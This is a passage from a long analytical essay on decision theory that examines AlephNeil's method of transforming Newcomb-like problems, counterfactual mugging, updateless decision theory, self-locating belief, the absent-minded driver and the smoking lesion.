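The transformation requires the traveller to ignore something she knows, which it didn't require of the chooser in Newcomb's problem. The chooser doesn't know what the closed box holds, so she has always had to give one instruction for both possibilities, but the traveller can see the bank and knows where she is in the game. AlephNeil accepts this, and says that anyone who considers unconditional expected utility deliberately "forgets" where she is. A critic will ask why she should forget something true and relevant, and the equivalence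 of the payoffs doesn't answer that.

For AlephNeil, part of the appeal is that the winning strategies in such cases are in a certain sense virtuous, since the people who do well are honest and meet their obligations. Other contributors objected that predictors aren't needed to explain this, because the usual account derives moral behaviour from repeated dealings. The two explanations may be more similar than they seem. Kovarik (2024) studied AI agents that watch a joint simulation of their situation before they act, and showed that the interaction is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated version of the original game. Existing results about repeated games, such as the folk theorems on which outcomes the players can sustain, therefore apply to it. AlephNeil also replaces a problem with a strategically equivalent one, but Kovarik's version has several players and converts the problem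 into a different kind of game.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov introduced a harder case in March 2009, in a LessWrong post called *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, which you know to be honest, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

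Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, the strategy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the strategy of refusing is worth $0. Anyone who heard of the arrangement in time would gladly bind themselves to pay, for instance by a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the toss.

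Omega makes its prediction after heads and asks for money after tails, so the prediction node and the real decision lie on different branches. Replacing the prediction node with a move by the chooser gives the chooser a move on the heads branch too, in the same information set as the real decision. AlephNeil describes the result as a coin toss in which you choose whether to push a button without seeing how the coin landed. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's story, pushing loses you $100 after tails and gains you $10,000 after heads. If you don't push, nothing happens.

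"Two-move version" is a loose name for this game, because each play contains only one move. The game has the same form as the street vendor's choice in the windowless garage: chance acts first, the chooser acts once without knowing the result, and her act affects the payoff but not the coin. CDT and EDT both value pushing at $4,950. AlephNeil finds this version "much less of a headache to think about". It is easier, mostly because the chooser no longer knows that the coin landed tails.

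The premise about parallel universes is meant to answer that complaint. If heads and tails both occur, the $100 paid in one universe is matched by $10,000 received in another, and the chooser who pays gets something real in return. Nesov's postscript makes this defence hard to use, because it stipulates that the coin is deterministic and so lands tails in the overwhelming majority of quantum worlds. Hardly any world then contains a version of the chooser who receives the $10,000. The payoffs calculated from the chooser's initial ignorance are still $4,950 and $0, so the button game remains strategically equivalent, but AlephNeil's reason for thinking that the equivalent game is the same game no longer holds.

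cousin_it notes that anybody who writes counterfactual mugging as a one-person tree has to include a decision node for Omega's simulation of the player. Some people accept this, while others feel that it leads to confusing questions about what it means to observe something. His example is a "logical coin", such as a digit of π that the chooser could work out by a long calculation. He suspects that paying is right there too, but thinks the tree has too little detail to show it.

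A commenter on Nesov's post raised a different difficulty by inventing No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Nesov's problem and the button game are still equivalent, since neither contains No-mega. But the example shows that the value of a strategy "at the outset" depends on which starting point one picks and what one expected to meet at that point.

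### Updateless decision theory

UDT grew out of these discussions. Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, it appeared on August 13, 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle, and did not yet use the name UDT. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. The consequences of returning Y include whatever happens in any program that calls S with input X, or that uses a different subroutine with logically the same output, such as an accurate prediction of S.

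The chooser's answer matters in two places in Dai's program for counterfactual mugging: S decides directly whether to hand over $100, and a function called Omega_Predict computes what S would have decided. The player starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves $0 on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves $100 on both. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Dai's algorithm never sets the probability of the other side of the coin to zero. It would ignore that side if its output made no difference there, but in this problem it does. AlephNeil's replacement goes further than Dai's program by treating the call to Omega_Predict as another call to S.

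McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, condensed the rule into a formula. Let f be a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E a possible history of the world, U(E) its utility, and M(f, E) the probability of that history if the agent implements f. Then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all histories. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value before looking at any input. When the input X arrives, it returns f*(X).

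This is Dai's 2010 revision of the theory. The first version chose the output for each input separately, which could leave the outputs poorly coordinated. Suppose someone shows you the result of a coin toss and offers you $10 or $20, but you get nothing if a simulation of you that saw the other side picks a different amount. If you and the simulation each expect the other to pick $10, picking $10 is best for each of you, so you can both settle on the smaller amount. The revised version chooses a complete mapping, which specifies an amount for each side of the coin. Picking $10 on both sides is worth $10, picking $20 on both is worth $20, and the two mixed mappings are worth nothing, so the revised rule selects $20 on both sides.

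The advance-choice version and UDT agree because the mapping f is a strategy. In that version the chooser picks f once, at the root of the tree. Everything that depends on f, including the forecast, comes after her choice and is an effect of it. The only remaining uncertainty is about coin tosses and the predictor's errors, which she cannot influence. These are the states K in the causal formula. CDT therefore values each f at the average of its payoffs over K, weighted by the states' unconditional probabilities. UDT's formula averages the same payoffs with the same weights, although it groups them by history. So a strategy is best according to CDT in the advance-choice version exactly when it is best according to UDT in the original. Both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, paying in town and paying Omega. The agreement extends to any finite problem in which the predictor's errors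 depend only on the strategy and chance.

The argument takes M(f, E) as given, and AlephNeil's trees come with the prediction nodes already marked. In the discussion of the essay, Nesov at first thought that UDT in general relied on the problem statement to list every place where the agent's decision counts. Dai corrected him, saying that the agent was supposed to know its own source code and discover which parts of the world copy or predict it. Dai added that the method for doing this apparently had problems that Dai didn't know how to solve.

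## What causal reasoning recommends in the transformed problem

AlephNeil's procedure involves solving the transformed problem, but it does not specify a decision rule. The rule does not matter in the advance-choice version, where CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. CDT does so only because the transformation puts the choice before the prediction, while EDT also recommends one box in the original problem.

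CDT values a move by its effects. In the two-move version, these depend on which of the two moves the agent is making. She can't tell which it is, so she also needs to assign a probability to each.

### Credence in making the predictor's move

Suppose first that the predictor never errs. If the chooser is moving in the predictor's place, picking "one box" instead of "two boxes" puts $1,000,000 in the closed box. If she is making the real move, it costs her $1,000, whatever the box holds. Let c be her credence (her degree of belief) that she is making the predictor's move. The causal advantage of one box is then

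c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000,

which is positive whenever c exceeds 1/1001. A credence of about 0.1% is enough.

With the 99% predictor, picking "one box" at the first move raises the chance of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99. This increase is worth $980,000, so the threshold becomes 1/981. For a predictor of accuracy R, picking "one box" at the first move is worth (2R − 1) × $1,000,000.

Every play contains one move of each kind, so the obvious credence c is one half. The advantage of one box is then 0.5 × $980,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $489,500, half the $979,000 by which "one box" beats "two boxes" as a strategy. With this credence, the chooser takes one box whenever R is above 0.5005, the same threshold that EDT gives in the original problem.

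A self-locating belief is a belief about which of several indistinguishable points one is currently at. The even split is easy to defend when every play contains both moves. Philosophers disagree about cases where chance determines how many such points there are, and their standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only, and if it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because only a third of the expected wakings follow heads. The thirder rule, also called the self-indication assumption (SIA), makes the credence in each point proportional to the expected number of times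 one would be there.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, build the same structure into Newcomb's problem. Their predictor tosses a coin. After heads it decides at random whether to fill the closed box, and after tails it simulates the chooser and copies her choice, which makes it 75% accurate. The chooser might be at any of three points: the real choice after heads, the real choice after tails, or the simulation. A thirder gives each point 1/3, while a halfer gives the heads point 1/2 and each tails point 1/4. Both therefore have a credence in being the simulation far above 1/1001, so both take one box. The thirder calculates the advantage of one-boxing as about $332,667, and the halfer as $249,250.

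At the outset, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. A play contains 1.5 decision points on average, so the difference per decision point is $332,667, which is the thirder's figure. The halfer's figure is lower, and with a weak enough predictor this changes the decision. If the predictor runs a simulation with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random, one-boxing is the better strategy when t is above 0.001. A thirder following CDT switches to one-boxing at the same point. A halfer's credence in being simulated is only t/2, so a halfer following CDT keeps taking both boxes until t reaches about 0.002.

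Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a general result of this kind for additive games, in which each decision adds a separate amount to the total payoff. Under CDT, a thirder always maximizes her expected payoff as judged in advance, but a halfer sometimes does not. Piccione and Rubinstein had noticed a related weakness in the halfer's position. If Beauty is a halfer and is offered a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails, she accepts each time. She wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, an average loss of 45 cents.

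Conitzer doubts that such results settle what Beauty should believe, since strange behaviour can have causes other than strange beliefs. AlephNeil offers an argument that doesn't involve betting. In this version, a calendar in Beauty's room shows one of two symbols, α or β, which stand for Monday and Tuesday in random order. The coin and the meaning of α make four equally likely combinations. If Beauty wakes and sees α, she can rule out only heads with α meaning Tuesday. Heads is true in one of the remaining three, so ordinary updating gives it a probability of 1/3. AlephNeil sees no reason why a symbol that tells her nothing about the coin should change her answer, so she should also answer 1/3 without the calendar.

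### A worse plan that survives every single change

The chooser needs a belief about what she does at the other decision point, as well as about which point she is at, because CDT holds the other move fixed while evaluating the present one. Cooper and colleagues call a policy "ratifiable" if someone who expects to follow it would see no gain in departing from it at the present point alone.

Suppose a two-move version pays 10 if both moves are A, 5 if both are B, and 0 if they differ. A chooser who expects to play B at the other point gets 5 from B now and 0 from A, so she plays B, whichever move she thinks she is making. No single change therefore improves on "always B", although "always A" pays twice as much. No single change improves on "always A" either, so the causal calculation gives no reason to choose one over the other. A follower of EDT treats playing A as evidence that she plays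 A at both points, so she compares 10 with 5 and chooses A.

Randomizing adds a third ratifiable policy. If she plays A with probability p at each point, tossing afresh each time, the policy is worth

10p² + 5(1 − p)².

Playing A now is worth 10p and playing B is worth 5(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/3, so a chooser who expects to randomize with that probability has no reason to change. But this policy is worth only 3.33, the lowest value for any p. Piccione and Rubinstein have a similar example without coin tosses, in which a forgetful chooser moves twice and cannot improve an inferior plan by changing either move alone.

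The value of a coin toss here depends on what the predictor sees. Suppose the first of the two moves represents a forecast.

| What the predictor does | Value of playing A with probability p | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees how the chooser's coin will land | 10p + 5(1 − p) | 7.50 | 5.05 |
| Sees only the odds and tosses its own coin at those odds | 10p² + 5(1 − p)² | 3.75 | 4.90 |
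| Sees only the odds and forecasts the likelier act (A in a tie) | 10p from p = 0.5 upwards, 5(1 − p) below | 5.00 | 4.95 |

With all three predictors, "always A" yields 10 and "always B" yields 5, so comparing pure strategies doesn't distinguish the predictors. But a chooser who starts from "always B" and gives A a small probability gains if the predictor sees the result of her toss, and loses if it sees only the odds. The tree with two independent tosses represents only the middle row. In the top row the two moves always match, so they are in effect a single move.

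The causal approach has the most trouble with the bottom row. No single toss alters the odds, so nothing inside this predictor could be taken by the chooser for one of her own acts. Cooper and colleagues concede that a predictor with access to a program's source code might well compute its probabilities directly instead of sampling a choice. They tried to accommodate such predictors by letting the present act stand in for the whole policy, but the results were neither intuitive nor in line with the best policy. Their other constructions require the forecast to vary continuously with the odds, and here it jumps at p = 0.5. They show that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable rule of self-location makes CDT always compatible with the best policy.

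### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the best-known problem about a chooser who can't tell two moves apart. A driver sits in a bar late at night, planning his way home. Turning off at the first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and turning off at the second takes him home (4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (1). The exits look alike, and at each of them he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Without randomizing, the best he can do is to continue every time, which is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

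4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

At an exit, though, he seems to have a reason to change his mind. If his plan is always to continue, he will pass both exits, so he has credence 1/2 that he is at each one. Turning off now looks to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the value of his plan. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so a thirder's credence in being at the first is 3/5. If he could now reset the probability for this exit and any later one, he would continue with a probability of only 1/3. The only plan he would never want to reset is continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

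The conflict disappears if the driver can change only his present move and the other move keeps its planned odds. Turning off is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which averages 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit (a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1) and 1 at the second, which averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the best plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) held in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that this analysis is correct and that there is no paradox, because at either exit he can determine only what he does there.

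In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) called this assumption plausible but not compelling. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that a change now is a one-off, with no bearing on what he will do when he faces identical circumstances again. One side holds the driver's move at the other intersection fixed because he can't influence it from where he is, while the other side treats his present move as evidence of what he does there. This resembles the dispute between CDT and EDT, with one man's two moves in place of a predictor and a chooser.

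The rule of self-location matters as much as the scope of his control. A halfer gives each complete route its original probability and divides it equally among the exits on that route. Combining each rule with each view of what the driver can change gives four different plans that he would be content to keep:

| What the driver can change | Rule | Probability of continuing | Value at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
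| The present move only | Thirder | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| The present move only | Halfer | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| This and any later move | Halfer | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| This and any later move | Thirder | 0.444 | 1.185 |

Only the first combination yields the best plan. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) nevertheless argues that the paradox depends on the thirder rule and that halfers face none. This is right if the halfer judges each plan by the probabilities of complete routes. Every route passes an exit, so reaching one doesn't change those probabilities, and each plan keeps the value it had at the bar. For the halfer figures in the table, the driver instead assigns a probability to being at each exit and then applies the plan's probabilities from there.

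The thirder also has an oddity to explain. He values the best plan at 4/3 at the bar but at 8/5 when he reaches an exit, so at the exit he would refuse an offer to quit that he had thought fair at the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. In their example, a car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. Before the trip, the chance that it will leave at the first exit is 1/2. By the thirder rule, a passenger who finds himself at an exit he can't identify puts that chance at 1/3.

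### The driver as a hitchhiker

We can check AlephNeil's claim that the driver's problem matches a probabilistic variant of Parfit's hitchhiker by relabelling "continue" as "pay" and "turn off" as "refuse". In the two-move version, refusing at the first move then gives the traveller 0. Once she is in town, refusing gives her 4 and paying gives her 1. The first move represents a rescuer who reads her probability of paying and picks her up with that probability. A traveller who pays with probability p therefore gets p × [p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4], which is the driver's formula.

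The two problems usually have different answers only because their payoffs differ. If rescue is worth v and payment costs k, a plan to pay with probability p is worth p(v − kp). This is highest at p = v/(2k), or at p = 1 if v/(2k) is above 1. In the driver's problem, v = 4 and k = 3, so the best p is 2/3. In AlephNeil's hitchhiker problem, v = 10 and k = 1, so the hitchhiker should always pay.

CDT with the thirder rule also recommends paying in the two-move version of the hitchhiker problem. A traveller who always pays makes both moves in every play. She has a credence of 1/2 that she is at each move, so she calculates that paying now gains her 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4. A traveller who always refuses knows she is at the first move, where switching to "pay" gets her to town. "Always refuse" is therefore not ratifiable, and this problem has no counterpart to "always B".

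### Why the best policy always passes the causal test

Causal reasoning permits the driver's best plan because of a general theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). The theorem concerns an agent who repeatedly observes something and acts on it, with no memory of earlier rounds. Any policy UDT recommends to such an agent is ratifiable under CDT when she locates herself by the thirder rule.

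The proof starts with a policy assumed to be the best and shifts a little probability from one act to another after some observation. The shift affects every point where the agent makes that observation, and to a first approximation its total effect is the sum of its effects at each point, weighted by how often she expects to be there. Those weights are the thirder's credences, except that they need not add up to 1. So if a thirder following CDT would prefer the second act, the shift would raise the expected utility at the outset, and the original policy wasn't the best one.

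In the driver's case, the plan's value changes at a rate of 4 − 6p as p increases. A thirder calculates that continuing is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than turning off, where 1 + p is the number of exits he expects to reach. The two expressions have the same sign for every p, and both are zero at p = 2/3.

The converse fails because the causal test detects only improvements that come from small changes in policy. In the matching problem, switching from "always B" to playing A with a small probability lowers the expected payoff, even though switching entirely to "always A" would double it. Taylor compares this with games in which the players share a goal but remain in an inferior equilibrium because no player gains by changing strategy alone. A UDT agent compares whole policies, so it never chooses "always B". An agent who follows CDT needs another way to pick the best of her ratifiable policies.

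Readers of the post pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the central result in a 1997 paper. The theorem assumes that someone has marked each copy of the agent in the predictor as a copy. Cooper and colleagues relax that condition. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first decision when she makes the second. If she cooperates both times, Dorothea's payoff rises by 3; otherwise her cooperation has no effect. Dorothea lowers her own payoff by 2 if she cooperates. Theodora's behaviour resembles Dorothea's but doesn't copy it. In effect, each time Theodora decides, she consults three simulated Dorotheas, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite.

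A thirder in Dorothea's position has a credence of 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations. On these credences, the best policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is ratifiable, but so are always defecting and the worst policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36. The method extends to any predictor whose forecast changes smoothly with the chooser's policy, whether or not it runs simulations. In those cases the credences describe how sensitive the forecast is to her policy, and it is less clear that they are beliefs about where she is.

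### The chooser who may be a simulation

Some philosophers think Newcomb's original problem already involves self-locating uncertainty. If the predictor works by simulating the chooser, she can't be sure she isn't the simulation. Neal, who first made this argument in 2006, develops it in detail in his August 2026 paper.

Neal argues that statistical prediction from a person's background can be accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree, but that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% seems to require a detailed simulation of her thoughts. Her choice might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal assumes functionalism about consciousness, which implies that such a simulation would be conscious and have thoughts like those of the real person. Someone deliberating about the boxes should then give a credence of 1/2 to being the real person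 and 1/2 to being the simulation.

The simulated person will presumably cease to exist soon after choosing and will never spend the money, so she also has to care what happens to the real one. If she didn't, she could ignore the possibility that she is simulated, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes as usual. Neal finds such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent, because who we are changes from minute to minute, and a person who cared only about her exact present self would have no reason to care about her own future either.

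Taking one box therefore has a causal advantage of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This figure, from Neal's scenario, does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, unlike the $489,500 from AlephNeil's tree. In the tree, errors occur after the first move and weaken its effect on the box. In Neal's scenario, errors occur because the simulated and real people sometimes choose differently, but the simulated person's choice still has its full effect. EDT also favours taking one box, by $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the causal figure, because one person's choice is evidence about the other's.

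Neal then considers an imperfect predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. Suppose the real person and the three simulated people each randomize separately, taking one box with the same probability p. A simulation affects the prediction only if the other two disagree, which is rare when p is close to 1, whereas the real person always gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The best p is about 0.99983, which yields eight cents more on average than certain one-boxing. CDT and EDT both endorse this p, provided that a person's choice of p is evidence about what the others do but the result of their randomizing is not. Neal takes the gain as evidence against the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always choose alike, because it depends on their sometimes choosing differently.

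Neal doubts that anyone could build such a predictor. The measurements and computing power it would need are far beyond present technology, and quantum mechanics forbids copying a physical state exactly. It is an open empirical question whether thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure without disturbing them. Neal guesses that a conscious and quite similar simulation is possible in principle, but that for some people it would often choose differently than they do. An AI program running on a digital computer could be copied exactly, but he sets that case aside because Newcomb's problem is about human choosers.

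He also accepts that uncertainty about being simulated may break the rules of the problem, under which the chooser knows that the boxes are already in place. If it does, he would say that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction cannot exist. Either way, he thinks the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is not evidence for EDT, because CDT also recommends one-boxing in the only scenario where such accuracy is conceivable.

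Neal assumes that the chooser knows how the predictor works, which matters because the threshold is so low. Suppose she only assigns probability s to the predictor running one faithful simulation of her. Her thirder credence in being that simulation is s/(1 + s), which exceeds the threshold of 1/1001 when s exceeds 1/1000. Under CDT, she should therefore take both boxes only if she is at least 99.9% sure that no such simulation exists.

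Neal's more realistic scenarios are set in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor reaches 80% accuracy from something like church membership lists or bowling scores. The chooser can be sure that she is not such a record, so her credence in making the predictor's move is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that a chooser might identify with a prediction even without a simulation, but their reason is that the prediction will match her act exactly, and predictions from these records are wrong one time in five. In the two-move version of this problem, however, the chooser's credence in making the predictor's move is still one half, only because the transformation replaced the record-based prediction with a move of hers.

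## Whether the transformation is well defined

Every decision problem is strategically equivalent to itself and many others. Newcomb's problem is equivalent to itself because each option can be paired with itself. A follower of CDT who uses Newcomb's problem as its own target takes both boxes there, so she also takes both in the original. If she uses the problem with the $990,000 bond instead, she buys the bond, which corresponds to taking one box. AlephNeil's procedure therefore has no definite result until someone says which targets it allows.

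### Which targets to allow

The natural rule, which AlephNeil's fourth step implies, is to allow only problems without prediction nodes. This excludes Newcomb's problem but leaves the bond, the host who fills the box after the choice, the two-move version and the advance-choice version. A CDT agent takes one box in all four.

This agreement is easy to explain for targets in which the chooser moves only once. Her choice neither influences earlier chance moves nor provides evidence about them, while later ones depend on it causally. The causal value of each act therefore equals the payoff of the corresponding strategy, so CDT recommends the strategy with the highest payoff. Equivalent problems have the same list of payoffs, so CDT gives the same answer for every target of this kind, except when there are ties.

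The agreement can fail when the target problem has two moves. In the matching problem, playing A with probability p at each move is worth 10p² + 5(1 − p)². In a second version, the agent chooses a binding p at the start, and a machine then makes both moves, playing A with probability p each time. Each p is worth the same in both versions, so the two problems are equivalent, and neither contains a prediction node. But in the binding version CDT compares every p and picks p = 1, which is worth 10. In the two-move version CDT permits p = 1 but also "always B", worth 5, and p = 1/3, worth 3.33.

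So the ban on prediction nodes is enough for Newcomb's problem, but not in general. In Newcomb's problem, with a 99% predictor that randomizes independently using the chooser's probabilities, one-boxing with probability p has an expected value of $11,000 + $979,000p. This increases with p, which rules out every inferior policy. For other problems, a defender could allow only targets with a single decision point, or tell the chooser to take the best of her ratifiable policies. Either addition restores a unique answer, but only by ensuring that the causal calculation selects the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. A chooser who already knows that she should adopt that strategy can find it by comparing the strategies directly, without the transformation.

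The number of simulations is also arbitrary, but this is harmless. A predictor that runs one simulation and copies its choice makes the same forecasts as one that runs two and ignores the second. With one simulation and a perfect predictor, the chooser splits her credence evenly between being real and being simulated, and taking one box has a causal advantage of $499,500. With an idle simulation added, she has a credence of 1/3 in being each of the three, and the advantage falls to ($1,000,000 − $1,000)/3 = $333,000. With k idle simulations it is $999,000/(k + 2), which shrinks as k grows but stays positive. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that a problem with one simulation model has infinitely many, and that under CDT with the thirder rule they all permit exactly the same policies.

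Some predictors have no such model. If a predictor works only from sampled choices, the probability of each forecast must be a polynomial in the probabilities of the chooser's acts that can be written without negative coefficients. Put in terms of boxes, one example from Cooper and colleagues is a predictor that fills the closed box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the chooser's probability of taking one box. The box is certainly full if she tosses a fair coin, and certainly empty if she has made up her mind either way. A predictor that ran N simulations of her could not achieve this. It would have to leave the box empty whenever all N simulations took two boxes, because that is what always happens when p = 0. But this also happens with probability 1/2ᴺ when p = 1/2, and the box should then certainly be full.

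The advance-choice version handles this predictor. A binding choice of p is worth $4,000,000p(1 − p) + $1,000(1 − p), which peaks at roughly $1,000,500 when p is about 0.4999. So AlephNeil's favourite kind of target, in which the chooser makes the predictor's move herself, exists for only some problems, and the advance-choice version covers more of them.

A two-boxer has a more basic complaint about the rule. AlephNeil avoids prediction nodes because the ordinary method of updating fails there, but a follower of CDT can still use the dominance argument. She may also deny that Newcomb's problem contains a prediction node, since the box is already full or empty when she chooses. She would then draw its contents as an ordinary chance move with a fixed probability q. Drawn this way, the original problem passes the test and can serve as its own target, and the solution is to take both boxes.

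### Payoffs with the forecast free or fixed

The disagreement about the drawing is also a disagreement about what each strategy earns. If the forecast varies with the strategy, the original problem and its two-move version match line by line:

| Strategy | Chance that the box is full | Payoff in the original | Payoff in the two-move version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
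| Two boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

A causalist who evaluates the strategies at the moment of choice holds the forecast fixed. The two-move version keeps its payoffs, because there the first move really does cause the box to be full or empty, but the original's payoffs change:

| Strategy | Chance that the box is full (original) | Payoff in the original | Payoff in the two-move version |
|---|---|---|---|
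| One box | q | $1,000,000q | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $11,000 |

No value of q makes these columns match, and neither does swapping the labels, because the two payoffs always differ by $1,000 in the original and by $979,000 in the two-move version. The problems are therefore not equivalent for this causalist. Her equivalent of Newcomb's problem would be something like holding a lottery ticket that wins $1,000,000 with probability q and being offered an extra $1,000. She takes the $1,000 and concludes that she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

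The payoffs the user puts in thus seem to settle what the procedure recommends. It recommends one box if the payoffs follow the forecast and two if they hold the forecast fixed. AlephNeil comes close to granting this in a technical note in the comments on *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, saying that one-boxing is optimal if you condition on nothing and two-boxing is optimal if you condition on the predictor's forecast. Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge it openly, defining a policy's advance value by conditioning on the policy and labelling this the EDT version of the idea.

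The best answer to the charge of circularity is that a causalist can accept everything in the first table. She agrees that people who follow the strategy "one box" average $990,000 and that those who follow "two boxes" average $11,000. If strategic equivalence just means that these averages match, she can accept the equivalence and still refuse to act on it. The disputed step is then the last one, where the chooser carries the answer back, and that step needs the invariance principle to support it.

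A causalist may accept the averages as causal values if she evaluates the strategies early enough. If the predictor will read her intentions tomorrow, forming the intention today to take one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this with the toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not you later drink it. He argues that in both problems you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. A two-boxer can therefore use the first table to evaluate intentions and still use the second to evaluate acts.

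This answer doesn't cover every predictor. Cooper and colleagues observe that if the forecast rests on DNA taken from the chooser at birth, committing to one box at any later age has no effect on it, so CDT favours two boxes even as an advance plan. To get $990,000 and $11,000 as causal values, one would have to imagine a chooser who exists before her own birth and picks her genes. The evidential averages are the same for the DNA test and for the predictor who reads intentions. Cooper and colleagues leave the mechanism of the dependence out of their formal set-up, so they do not try to calculate the causal values of advance plans where these differ from the evidential ones.

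### The smoking lesion

The mechanism matters most in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but shares a genetic cause, the lesion, with cancer. We can choose numbers that make the case match Newcomb's problem exactly. Let good health be worth $1,000,000 to the chooser and the pleasure of smoking $1,000. Everybody with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Half the population smokes, and 99% of smokers and 1% of abstainers have the lesion.

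Abstaining now corresponds to taking one box. Without the lesion, an abstainer has $1,000,000 and a smoker has $1,001,000. With it, an abstainer has nothing and a smoker has $1,000. Abstainers average $990,000 and smokers $11,000. The philosopher Stern defines Newcomb problems as those in which an option dominates the others according to CDT but EDT counts against it, and this definition is broad enough to include such cases.

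Yet many people who would take one box would also smoke. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky proposes a theory meant to give the one-box answer in Newcomb's problem and the causal answer in "Solomon's Problem", another case with a common cause. Anyone who wants both answers has to find a difference between the cases, and there is none in the payoffs.

AlephNeil noticed the difficulty. At first sight, the essay says, the lesion's tree is the same as that of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. Its way out is to redraw the tree with a chance node in place of the prediction node. With half the population carrying the lesion, the values become:

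| Choice | Lesion as a prediction node | Lesion as a chance node |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Smoke | $11,000 | $501,000 |

UDT then recommends smoking. AlephNeil's justification starts from Dai's picture of the chooser as a program whose source code "we" control. In Newcomb's problem, Omega reads the code but doesn't alter it. The lesion somehow makes people choose to smoke without changing what they want, which can only mean that part of their code was in place before they could choose it. UDT erases any existing code before deciding what to write, so it discards the correlation.

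One commenter who otherwise praised the essay wrote that reframing the lesion to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". Another complained that the diagrams needed a whole paragraph to tell the two problems apart. The first objection is reasonable, because the same redrawing would reverse the answer to Newcomb's problem. If a chance move that fills the box half the time replaces the forecast, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. The choice of which nodes are chance nodes therefore determines the answer before any calculation.

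AlephNeil needs a reason for redrawing one tree and not the other. An example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI decision-making, suggests one. In MIRI's 2017 exchange *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, Soares describes an agent who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. She is also told that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her. A follower of EDT reasons that taking the $100 means losing $900 overall, so she takes the $1, and what she was told is true. A follower of CDT takes the $100 unless a ray makes her take the $1, so what she was told is false.

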